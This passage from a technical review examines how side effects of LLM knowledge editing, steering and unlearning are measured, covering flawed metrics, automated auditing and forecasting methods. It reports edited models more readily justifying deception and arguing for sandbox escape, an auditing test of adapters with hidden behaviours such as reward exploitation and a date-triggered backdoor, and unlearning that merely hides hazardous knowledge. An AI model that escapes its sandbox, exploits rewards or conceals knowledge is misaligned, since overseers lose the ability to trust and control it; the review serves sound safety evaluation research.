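Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested a simpler consequence. If an edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the model should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". After 2,000 CounterFact edits with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer to 95.6% of ordinary prompts, but also to 73.1% of prompts ending in "is not".

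The problem was much smaller on another dataset, Wiki-Counterfact, at 65.4% and 4.2%. The main results also omit the unedited model, which might have completed some of these prompts with "English" because that was correct before the edit. A true-or-false test avoids this difficulty. After MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5-7B, the model gave the new answer to 93.4% of CounterFact prompts but judged only 37.3% of the new facts to be true.

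### When the test gives away the answer

Many editing papers score answers with teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and checks whether it predicts each next token. If the correct answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model starts with "Luis", the test replaces "Luis" with "Horacio", and the model can still get credit for "Coppola".

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much this and other shortcuts inflate scores. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 ordinary questions, and used edits to correct the ones a model got wrong. Across six methods on Llama 2 7B, the edited model answered an average of 38.5% correctly in a realistic test, while earlier papers reported about 96%.

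To find the cause, they changed the test procedure in steps, using 3,000 questions and Llama 3 8B. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above. The WISE method stores edits in an added memory.

| Test procedure | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100% | 90.8% |
| Add task instructions to the prompt | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 83.8% |
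| Stop feeding in the correct tokens | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% | 59.2% |
| Have a language model judge the answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% | 48.2% |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 10.8% |

For ROME, removing teacher forcing lowered the score by 8 points, but letting the model generate until it stopped on its own lowered it by 23. The usual test cuts off the reply at the length of the correct answer, which hides whatever follows. One edited model repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over, and another correctly gave "April 1st" but added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Models without chat training often keep generating text after answering even without editing, so editing may not have caused all of these errors.

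The same shortcuts can hide side effects. After 1,000 consecutive edits with WISE, Llama 3's locality was 74.3% in the usual test but 10.4% in the realistic one.

### Comparing the model with its earlier self

Some locality tests compare the edited model's answers with those in a dataset, even when the unedited model did not give those answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, put 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE to an unedited Llama 3 8B. Its answers agreed with the dataset 33% of the time. Under teacher forcing, the model scored 40.6% on the questions where its answers agreed with the dataset and 37.6% on those where they did not, so the score barely reflected what the model knew.

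CounterFact's usual test has a different weakness. It checks whether the correct answer is more probable than the new one, so it can miss changes in the model's most probable next token. The researchers made 2,000 edits with MEMIT and varied the weight it gives to protecting other facts by a factor of 10,000. The usual score stayed between 87.1% and 89.7%, while the share of prompts on which the most probable next token stayed the same ranged from 74.1% to 95.4%.

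The choice of measure can change how methods compare. With 2,000 CounterFact edits in one batch, AlphaEdit and MEMIT had similar scores on the usual test (87.2% and 87.7%). But AlphaEdit preserved the top token less often than MEMIT (71.2% vs. 76.8%) and had a higher KL divergence (0.63 vs. 0.43). The top-token and KL measures cover only the first token after the question, so a harmless change from "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" to "MIT" would count as damage.

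Papers still measure side effects in different ways. *HoReN* (2026) compares the edited model's output with the unedited model's, while *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) uses the dataset's answers for ZsRE and the two-answer comparison for CounterFact. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) adds KL divergence and the overlap between the edited and unedited models' 1, 5 or 10 most probable tokens.

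### How an average can hide a ruined context

Researchers can also measure the KL divergence between the original and edited models on random text, which doesn't require choosing test questions. Calculating it over every possible continuation would be too slow, so *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) averages the divergence across the tokens of sampled text.

Suppose we test an edit on 10,000 contexts. In 9,999 of them, the predictions barely change and the divergence is 0.0001. In the remaining context, the correct token falls from 99% to 1% and a wrong token rises from 1% to 99%. The divergence there is:

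0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.01) + 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.99) = 4.50

The average over all contexts is still tiny:

(9,999 × 0.0001 + 4.50) / 10,000 = 0.00055

Another edit could produce the same average by slightly shifting every prediction, for example by moving two equally likely tokens to about 51.7% and 48.3%. Only the first edit has reversed an answer. This reversal does not show up in the median or the 99th percentile, which are both 0.0001 for the first edit. It shows up in the maximum only if the sample includes the damaged context. If such contexts make up one in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including one, and we would need a sample of about 30,000 for a 95% chance.

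Perplexity has the same problem. If each context contributes one token and the original perplexity is 10, the ruined prediction raises it to only about 10.005. *KLOD* (2026) argues that small, widespread shifts can matter too, because they may accumulate over many edits and reduce locality.

Perplexity is much better at detecting edits that ruin the whole model. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports perplexity after individual ROME edits from CounterFact. A single edit raised it above 1,000 in 77 cases for GPT-2 XL, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama 2 7B. These cases were rare enough to go unnoticed in average scores.

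Locality could be badly misleading in such cases. One edit changed the manufacturer of Apple's Motion software to Microsoft. GPT-2 XL's locality score was perfect after this edit, but its perplexity rose from 68 to 6,275 and its accuracy on a test of physical common sense fell to 55%, where guessing would give 50%. After another edit, locality was zero, but perplexity and accuracy stayed at their pre-edit values of 68 and 71%.

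### Testing general abilities

Benchmarks of general ability can show which skills an edit has damaged. *MetaKE* (2026) tests sentiment, paraphrase, grammar and inference as well as MMLU, since a model could get worse at grammar without forgetting facts. Average scores can miss narrow damage. For example, some edits to memorised text left benchmark scores almost unchanged but made the model get particular words wrong.

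*MedKIT* (2026), which tests ways of adding medical knowledge to models, measures side effects with questions about neighbouring facts and a broad set of ability tests. MEMIT and AlphaEdit damaged both neighbouring facts and general abilities. Methods that store new knowledge in added components largely preserved the neighbouring facts.

### Designing a fair test

A fair test of whether choosing neurons makes an edit more precise would include the six elements in this table. None of these evaluations includes all six.

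| Evaluation | Unedited model | Random neurons | Equal edit success | Free generation | Several edit orders | Confidence intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact+ | Yes | No | No | No | Single edits only | Yes |
| RippleEdits | To filter questions | No | Successful edits only | Yes | Single edits only | No |
| QAEdit | For locality | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| FiNE's main tests | Yes | Yes | No | For fluency | Single edits only | Yes |
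| The 2026 locality study | Yes | No | No | No | One batch only | No |

The unedited model should answer every question with the same prompt as the edited model, or errors that the prompt causes may be mistaken for side effects of the edit. If replies involve random sampling, the unedited model should answer each question twice to show how much its answers vary without the edit.

The control should edit the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers and fit the changes just as carefully. Repeating it with several random sets would show whether one set happened to do unusually well or badly.

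Methods should also be compared at equal edit success. In the 2026 locality study, WISE preserved the top token on 97.7% of CounterFact prompts but installed only 18% of the new facts, while MEMIT preserved 76.8% and installed 97.4%. Researchers could vary the strength of each method and compare side effects where both install, say, 95% of the facts. RippleEdits scores only successful edits, which leaves each method with a different set of facts. Scoring only the edits that succeeded with every method would be better.

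For free generation, the model should generate its reply until it stops on its own, and the grader should read the whole reply. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) reports locality both with and without teacher forcing, which shows how much the procedure affects the locality results.

Sequential edits need several random orders. The 100 edits by Hakimi and colleagues looked almost harmless in one order and ruinous in another.

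On GPT-J, random neurons scored slightly higher than FiNE's chosen ones on relation specificity, but Pan and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals of about one point either way, so the difference doesn't show that random neurons are better. A more sensitive analysis would calculate the difference for each edit and then an interval for the average difference. It should group all questions about the same edit, because a single bad edit can change many answers at once.

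## How are side effects found that nobody planned to test for?

After ten ROME edits, most of them about people's deaths, relatives and universities, Llama 3 8B began to mention Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in unrelated text. Researchers found this by having language models compare the edited model's replies with the original's. A list of locality questions would probably have missed it. Other researchers try to forecast side effects before intervening, or compare a changed model with its original neuron by neuron. So far, researchers have applied these methods to whole-matrix edits, steering and fine-tuning, but not to edits confined to chosen neurons.

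### Comparing free-form replies

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, compare an original model with a changed one in five steps:

1. They sort a large set of prompts into groups on similar topics. Both models answer every prompt in their own words, with the same sampling settings.
2. They set aside some of each group's prompts. From the rest, GPT-5 reads 20 replies by each model and writes a hypothesis of up to 100 words about how the two differ.
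3. A cheaper language model, the judge, sees the hypothesis and one reply to a held-out prompt, but not which model wrote it. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the reply matches the description of the original model. This step uses equal numbers of replies from both models.
4. A statistical test checks whether the ratings separate the two models better than chance, with a correction for the number of hypotheses.
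5. GPT-5 groups the hypotheses that pass into themes.

The held-out prompts are needed because any two sets of 20 replies differ in some way. One model may happen to mention dogs more often, and a hypothesis about dogs would then fit those replies but fail on new ones.

The researchers measure how well a hypothesis works by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the judge rates a random reply from the original model higher than a random reply from the changed one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

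The correction matters because there are so many hypotheses. If two models were identical and the researchers tested 135 hypotheses at the usual 5% level, about seven would pass by luck. They therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest i for which:

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i / 135) × 0.05

The i hypotheses with the smallest p-values then pass. On average, at most about 5% of the hypotheses that pass should be false discoveries. If only one hypothesis passes, its p-value must be below 0.0004, but if 41 pass, the largest of their p-values only has to be below 0.015. With 200 held-out replies, chance alone gives the AUC a standard deviation of about 0.04, so these limits correspond to AUCs of about 0.64 and 0.59.

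To check that the procedure can find a known difference, Pope and colleagues told one copy of a Gemini model to answer as someone with a particular trait, such as belief in Hinduism. They tested 36 traits this way, looking for each using only prompts about the other 35. In every run, at least one group of prompts revealed the trait, and on average 65% of the groups did. Opposition to LGBTQ rights was the hardest to find, at 10%, probably because the model tended to avoid expressing it. These differences, with an average AUC of 0.94, were much larger than those an edit usually makes, so the test doesn't show how many subtle changes the procedure misses.

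### Ten edits to Llama 3 8B

The researchers took ten edits from ZsRE and made them one after another with ROME. One edit changed the place of death of Abel Seyler, an eighteenth-century theatre director, to Tirana, the capital of Albania. Another placed Mohammad Naseem in Tajikistan. Others changed a parent, a university, or the year a missile entered service. The edits worked by the usual measure, as average accuracy on the edit prompts rose from 36% to 98%. Locality on facts about similar subjects averaged 80%.

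Pope and colleagues compared the edited and original models on three sets of prompts. Persona contains statements about 135 traits and views, and the model is asked whether it would make each one. BOLD contains the openings of Wikipedia sentences for the model to complete. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. For comparison, they also audited two models changed by further training. The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs.

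| Change to the model | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ROME edits, Llama 3 8B | 41.0 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Training on another model's reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B | 108.0 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Training to forget Harry Potter, Llama 2 7B | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

The zero in the last row is reassuring about false alarms. The researchers used 400 held-out replies per hypothesis for that model, twice as many as for the edited one, and still found no difference on Persona. The rows are hard to compare, though, because the number of replies varies. The researchers used only 120 for the model trained on reasoning, so a hypothesis about that model needed a higher AUC to pass. This may partly explain why ten edits appear to have changed more on BOLD than the reasoning training did.

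The hypotheses about the edited model had three main themes. The first was that it drifted to unrelated subjects, especially politics and human rights in Belarus, Albania and the USSR. On one group of BOLD prompts about entertainers, the original model wrote ordinary biographies, while the edited model often described the same people as political figures with Soviet or Albanian connections. The second was that it tended to treat prompts as psychological assessments, with diagnostic labels and rating scales. The third was that it more often endorsed maximising utility or gaining dominance, and more readily justified harm or deception.

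Pope and colleagues attribute the first theme to spillover from the edited facts. This is plausible for Albania, because Tirana was one of the new answers. None of the ten edits mentions Belarus or the USSR, although they do include Tajikistan, a former Soviet republic, and the Kh-58, a Soviet missile. Pope and colleagues suspect that the assessment style comes from the question format of the edit prompts. They could have tested both explanations by undoing one edit at a time or by making ten edits unrelated to the region, but they did neither.

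### What a yes/no test missed

The usual way to score Persona is to compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the model's next token. The ten edits changed almost nothing by this measure, moving the probability of agreeing with a statement by an average of 1.5 percentage points across the 135 categories. But Pope and colleagues picked out several categories where the written replies differed.

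| Persona category | Original model's replies | Edited model's replies | Change in agreement (points) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | Personal accounts of distress and coping | A clinical voice, with diagnoses and named scales | −0.5 | 0.73 |
| Extraversion | Discussion of what trait words mean | Labels such as "social anxiety" and survey questions | +0.5 | 0.67 |
| Wanting to maximise its impact | Practical limits and personal relationships | Spending all resources on ambitious goals | −0.6 | 0.60 |
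| Wanting to escape a sandbox (a restricted test environment) | Sandboxes as a technical safety tool | Sandboxes as imprisonment, with more arguments for escape | −1.1 | 0.58 |

The evidence for a change in style is stronger than for a change in ethics. An AUC of 0.58 is close to the lowest that could pass, and the sandbox hypothesis did no better than guessing on prompts from other categories (0.49). The hypotheses that passed averaged an AUC of 0.63 on Persona, compared with 0.71 on BOLD and TruthfulQA. The ethical shift therefore needs a targeted test before anyone treats it as a typical effect of editing facts.

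Steering can also damage a model's written answers in ways that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss. Harabor, Ye and colleagues found this in *Ghost Hunt* when they tried to use steering to switch off hidden behaviours in 16 models.

### How far to trust the comparison

Many accepted hypotheses describe the same change in different groups of prompts, so their number is not a count of side effects. The number also depends heavily on the judge. On the edited model, an average of 29 hypotheses per prompt set passed with the usual judge, a Qwen model, but 14 passed with a Gemini model and 17 with GPT-5 nano. With each judge, the edits ranked below training on reasoning and above unlearning Harry Potter in how much they changed the model. Even with the same judge, the Persona count had a standard deviation of 12 across the three runs.

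A hypothesis can also pass the test when parts of it are false. Suppose a hypothesis describes the edited model as clinical, brief and dishonest. If the model is only clinical, the judge may still identify enough of its replies for the whole hypothesis to pass. The themes make the results easier to read, but Pope and colleagues did not test them separately.

The biggest limit is the choice of prompts. If the researchers had audited the Harry Potter model only on Persona, they would have found nothing. On BOLD, the model left more sentences unfinished and gave people the wrong roles, though these effects were mild, with a highest AUC of 0.64. Rare failures are even harder to find. After one edit, OLMo-7B could no longer complete "Mishcon de Reya", and an audit would miss this unless a prompt happened to involve that law firm.

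None of the studies discussed here, including Pope and colleagues', audited an edit confined to chosen neurons. FiNE would be a good candidate, because its edit to Pooja Hegde's citizenship might make a model mention Terengganu in text about other Indian people, much as Llama 3 started mentioning Albania. The audit should also edit randomly chosen neurons as a control, with the same prompts and judge for both edits. It would be fairly cheap, since the ROME audit cost about $0.10 per hypothesis in API fees, or about $20 for all 200.

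Anyone who knows the edit can also choose better prompts. An auditor could compute how strongly each token in a large collection of text triggers the edit (the neuron's activation or, for ROME, the key's match with C⁻¹k*) and use the passages with the most extreme values as prompts. This would find the contexts where the edit is strongest, even if they are too rare to appear in a standard prompt set. It would not find every context where an answer changes, because even a weak effect can change the answer when two options are nearly tied.

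### Forecasting the side effects of steering

Auditing requires a model that has already been changed. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tried to predict side effects from the original model alone. They studied 67 behaviours (including thoroughness, showing initiative and detecting harmful intent) in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

They first measured the side effects directly so they could check the forecasts against them. For each behaviour, they built a steering vector from prompts that express the behaviour and prompts that suppress it. They added the vector to the residual stream at a middle layer, at every token, using five strengths. A language model then scored the replies to 96 prompts on all 67 behaviours, from 1 to 4. The side effect on each behaviour is the slope of its score as the steering gets stronger. This took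 about 128,000 replies per model.

Steering reliably changed the intended behaviour for 47 to 52 of the 67 vectors, depending on the model. On average, each of these vectors also significantly changed about 22 other behaviours in Gemma 3 4B and 32 or 33 in the other two models. A typical significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, whereas steering in random directions moved scores by about 0.007 points. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards more initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent affected nine.

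Many of these effects share a cause. A single pattern, in which replies become either more elaborate or more terse, explained about 64% of the variation in all three models. But the effect of steering one behaviour on another often differed from the reverse effect. Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, while steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

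Cosine similarity, a common shortcut for predicting side effects, cannot account for two steering vectors that affect each other's target behaviors in opposite directions. It measures how closely the vectors' directions match and is the same whichever vector comes first, so it gives the same forecast for both effects. The best version that Ong and colleagues tried explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Low similarity to the refusal direction was no evidence that a vector would not affect refusal.

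Their own method uses two linear models, both fitted to ordinary replies without steering. The first is a matrix A that predicts the residual stream four to five layers later from its value at the steered layer. The second is a probe rⱼ for each behaviour j, which predicts the behaviour's score from the later residual stream. For a steering vector dᵢ, the forecast is:

forecast = rⱼ · (A dᵢ)

Suppose dᵢ is (1, 0), the layers in between turn it into (0.2, 0.9), and the probe is (−0.1, 1). The forecast is the dot product of the last two, −0.02 + 0.9 = 0.88, so the behaviour should increase. Taking the dot product of the probe with dᵢ itself gives −0.1, which has the wrong sign because it leaves out the effect of the layers in between.

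Ong and colleagues tested the forecasts on behaviours whose measured side effects they had held back. Among the tenth of effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The forecasts were less good at ranking all the side effects of one vector, with a rank correlation of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured effects, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for ordinary cosine similarity. Side effects measured on two separate sets of prompts correlated at 0.73 to 0.86, so the forecasts leave most of the predictable variation unexplained.

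Better probes would probably help most. When the researchers applied the same probes to activations from actual steering, the rankings improved only slightly, even though they had already excluded 21 to 30 behaviours per model that the probes could not detect reliably. The method also predicts the direction of a behaviour's change better than its size. Knowing which behaviours are generally sensitive to steering was a better guide to which would change most, but learning this requires the compute-intensive measurements.

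Language models produced all the scores. A second model judge agreed closely with the first, but blind human ratings reproduced its ordering on only four of the 15 behaviours checked. The forecasts therefore predict a model judge's scores, which may differ from what a person would notice.

### Could the forecasts work for weight edits?

Ong and colleagues tested only steering. Part of their method should also work for weight edits, because a weight edit also adds a vector to the residual stream. Before changing any weights, an editor could substitute that vector (z for a single neuron, Λ for ROME) for the steering vector and predict which behaviours it would increase or decrease.

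The main difference is that steering adds the vector at every token, while an edit adds it only where its trigger is active. A gated neuron with a negative activation also reverses the vector. A forecast for an edit would need to account for this, perhaps by averaging over typical text. ROME is an especially poor fit because it acts mainly at the subject's last token. Edits that change neurons in several layers, such as FiNE's, would need a separate map for each layer.

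DPN-LE, the method for changing personality, is a closer match because it is a form of steering. Someone could therefore use the forecasts to choose neurons, for example by leaving out those whose contributions are predicted to reduce honesty, but this is untested.

A forecast also covers only behaviours for which somebody has built a probe. None of the 67 behaviours is a tendency to write about Albania, so such a forecast could not have predicted that drift. But checking a long list of behaviours takes little compute. The probes and map need at most about 2,000 ordinary replies, so an editor can screen hundreds of possible edits and run the full comparison only on those that look risky.

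### Comparing models neuron by neuron

A change in behaviour may not appear in any of the replies an auditor collects. Shone and Dunlap therefore compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. In Part 1, they argued that a neuron's output is usually easy to interpret. In Part 2, they found that fine-tuning appears to reuse neurons for the functions they learned in pretraining, so an auditor can use what is known about a neuron in the original model to interpret a change in the fine-tuned one.

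Shone and Dunlap used neurons to steer models and also tested them as detectors of harmful text. Either a Claude agent or a similarity search chose the neurons, using the texts that activate them most, automatic descriptions of them, and J-lens readings of their output vectors. The chosen neurons generally beat keyword and similarity searches, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Someone editing a model could so use existing neurons to look for harmful content in the edited model's replies without collecting labels, with some loss of accuracy.

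新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, describes a blind auditing test on 68 LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weight changes that fine-tune a model. Of these, 58 contained a hidden behaviour, such as a false fact or a habit of exploiting flaws in a reward, and ten were clean. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to identify each hidden behaviour three times with each of three sets of tools.

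| Auditor's tools | Hidden behaviours identified |
|---|---|
| The model's replies | 40% |
| Replies, plus steering along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
| Replies and steering, plus neuron readings | 75% |

One adapter made the model talk about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the replies. The auditor with neuron readings still identified it in all three attempts. A method that only compares replies, like that of Pope and colleagues, would have missed it with the same prompts.

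The percentages cover only the 58 adapters with something to find, so they don't measure how often the auditor raised a false alarm on the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the answers, although it had descriptions of the training to check them against. Most of these adapters came from training that deliberately taught a behaviour. The accidental effects of a factual edit may be weaker and more scattered, and so harder to spot among thousands of small changes.

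When an edit is known, an auditor doesn't need to search for the changed neurons and could use the J-lens to see what the added vector promotes. If the vector that installs "Tirana" also promotes "Albania" and "Soviet", the editor has a reason to test for drift towards those subjects. The auditor could also run the original and edited models on ordinary text and look for neurons in later layers whose activations have changed. None of the studies discussed here tested either approach on factual edits.

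### Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

Examining neurons can also help show whether an apparent success is real. Shone and Dunlap examined models that had undergone unlearning, training meant to make them forget hazardous knowledge. The usual test is WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. According to 新智元, some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%, no better than guessing among four options.

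Shone and Dunlap also scored the same questions without the letters A to D, by comparing the probabilities that a model gave to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 unlearned models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

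The models seem to hide the correct answer in at least two ways. In some models, including those that look most successful on the multiple-choice test, text about cybersecurity acts like a backdoor trigger and disrupts the model's internal computation. In others, the correct answer appears to form partway through the layers, and later layers suppress it. Hiding an answer can still help keep it from ordinary users, but it gives much less protection when people can modify the model's weights.

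The other nine models may not have forgotten the answers. An unlearning method could disturb how a model ranks answers just as it disturbs how the model chooses a letter, so failing this test is also weak evidence that the knowledge was removed. Testing for hidden knowledge requires asking in several ways. Comparing typical replies would not be enough, because unlearning is meant to keep the knowledge out of those replies.

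The same check would be useful after a factual edit. If an edit changes a model's answer for the host of the next Olympic Games from Tokyo to Los Angeles, an editor could check how highly the model still ranks Tokyo, both on the edited prompt and on rewordings of it. A high rank would suggest that the edit has overridden the old fact without removing it.

Removing a fact can unexpectedly lead a model to give a plausible false answer. 新智元 reports that the researchers had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to remove the right answer for 15 of the 18 facts they tested in Part 1. When they removed Gabriel García Márquez as the answer to who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer, instead of answering "I don't know". A test that only checks whether the old answer is gone would count this as a success.
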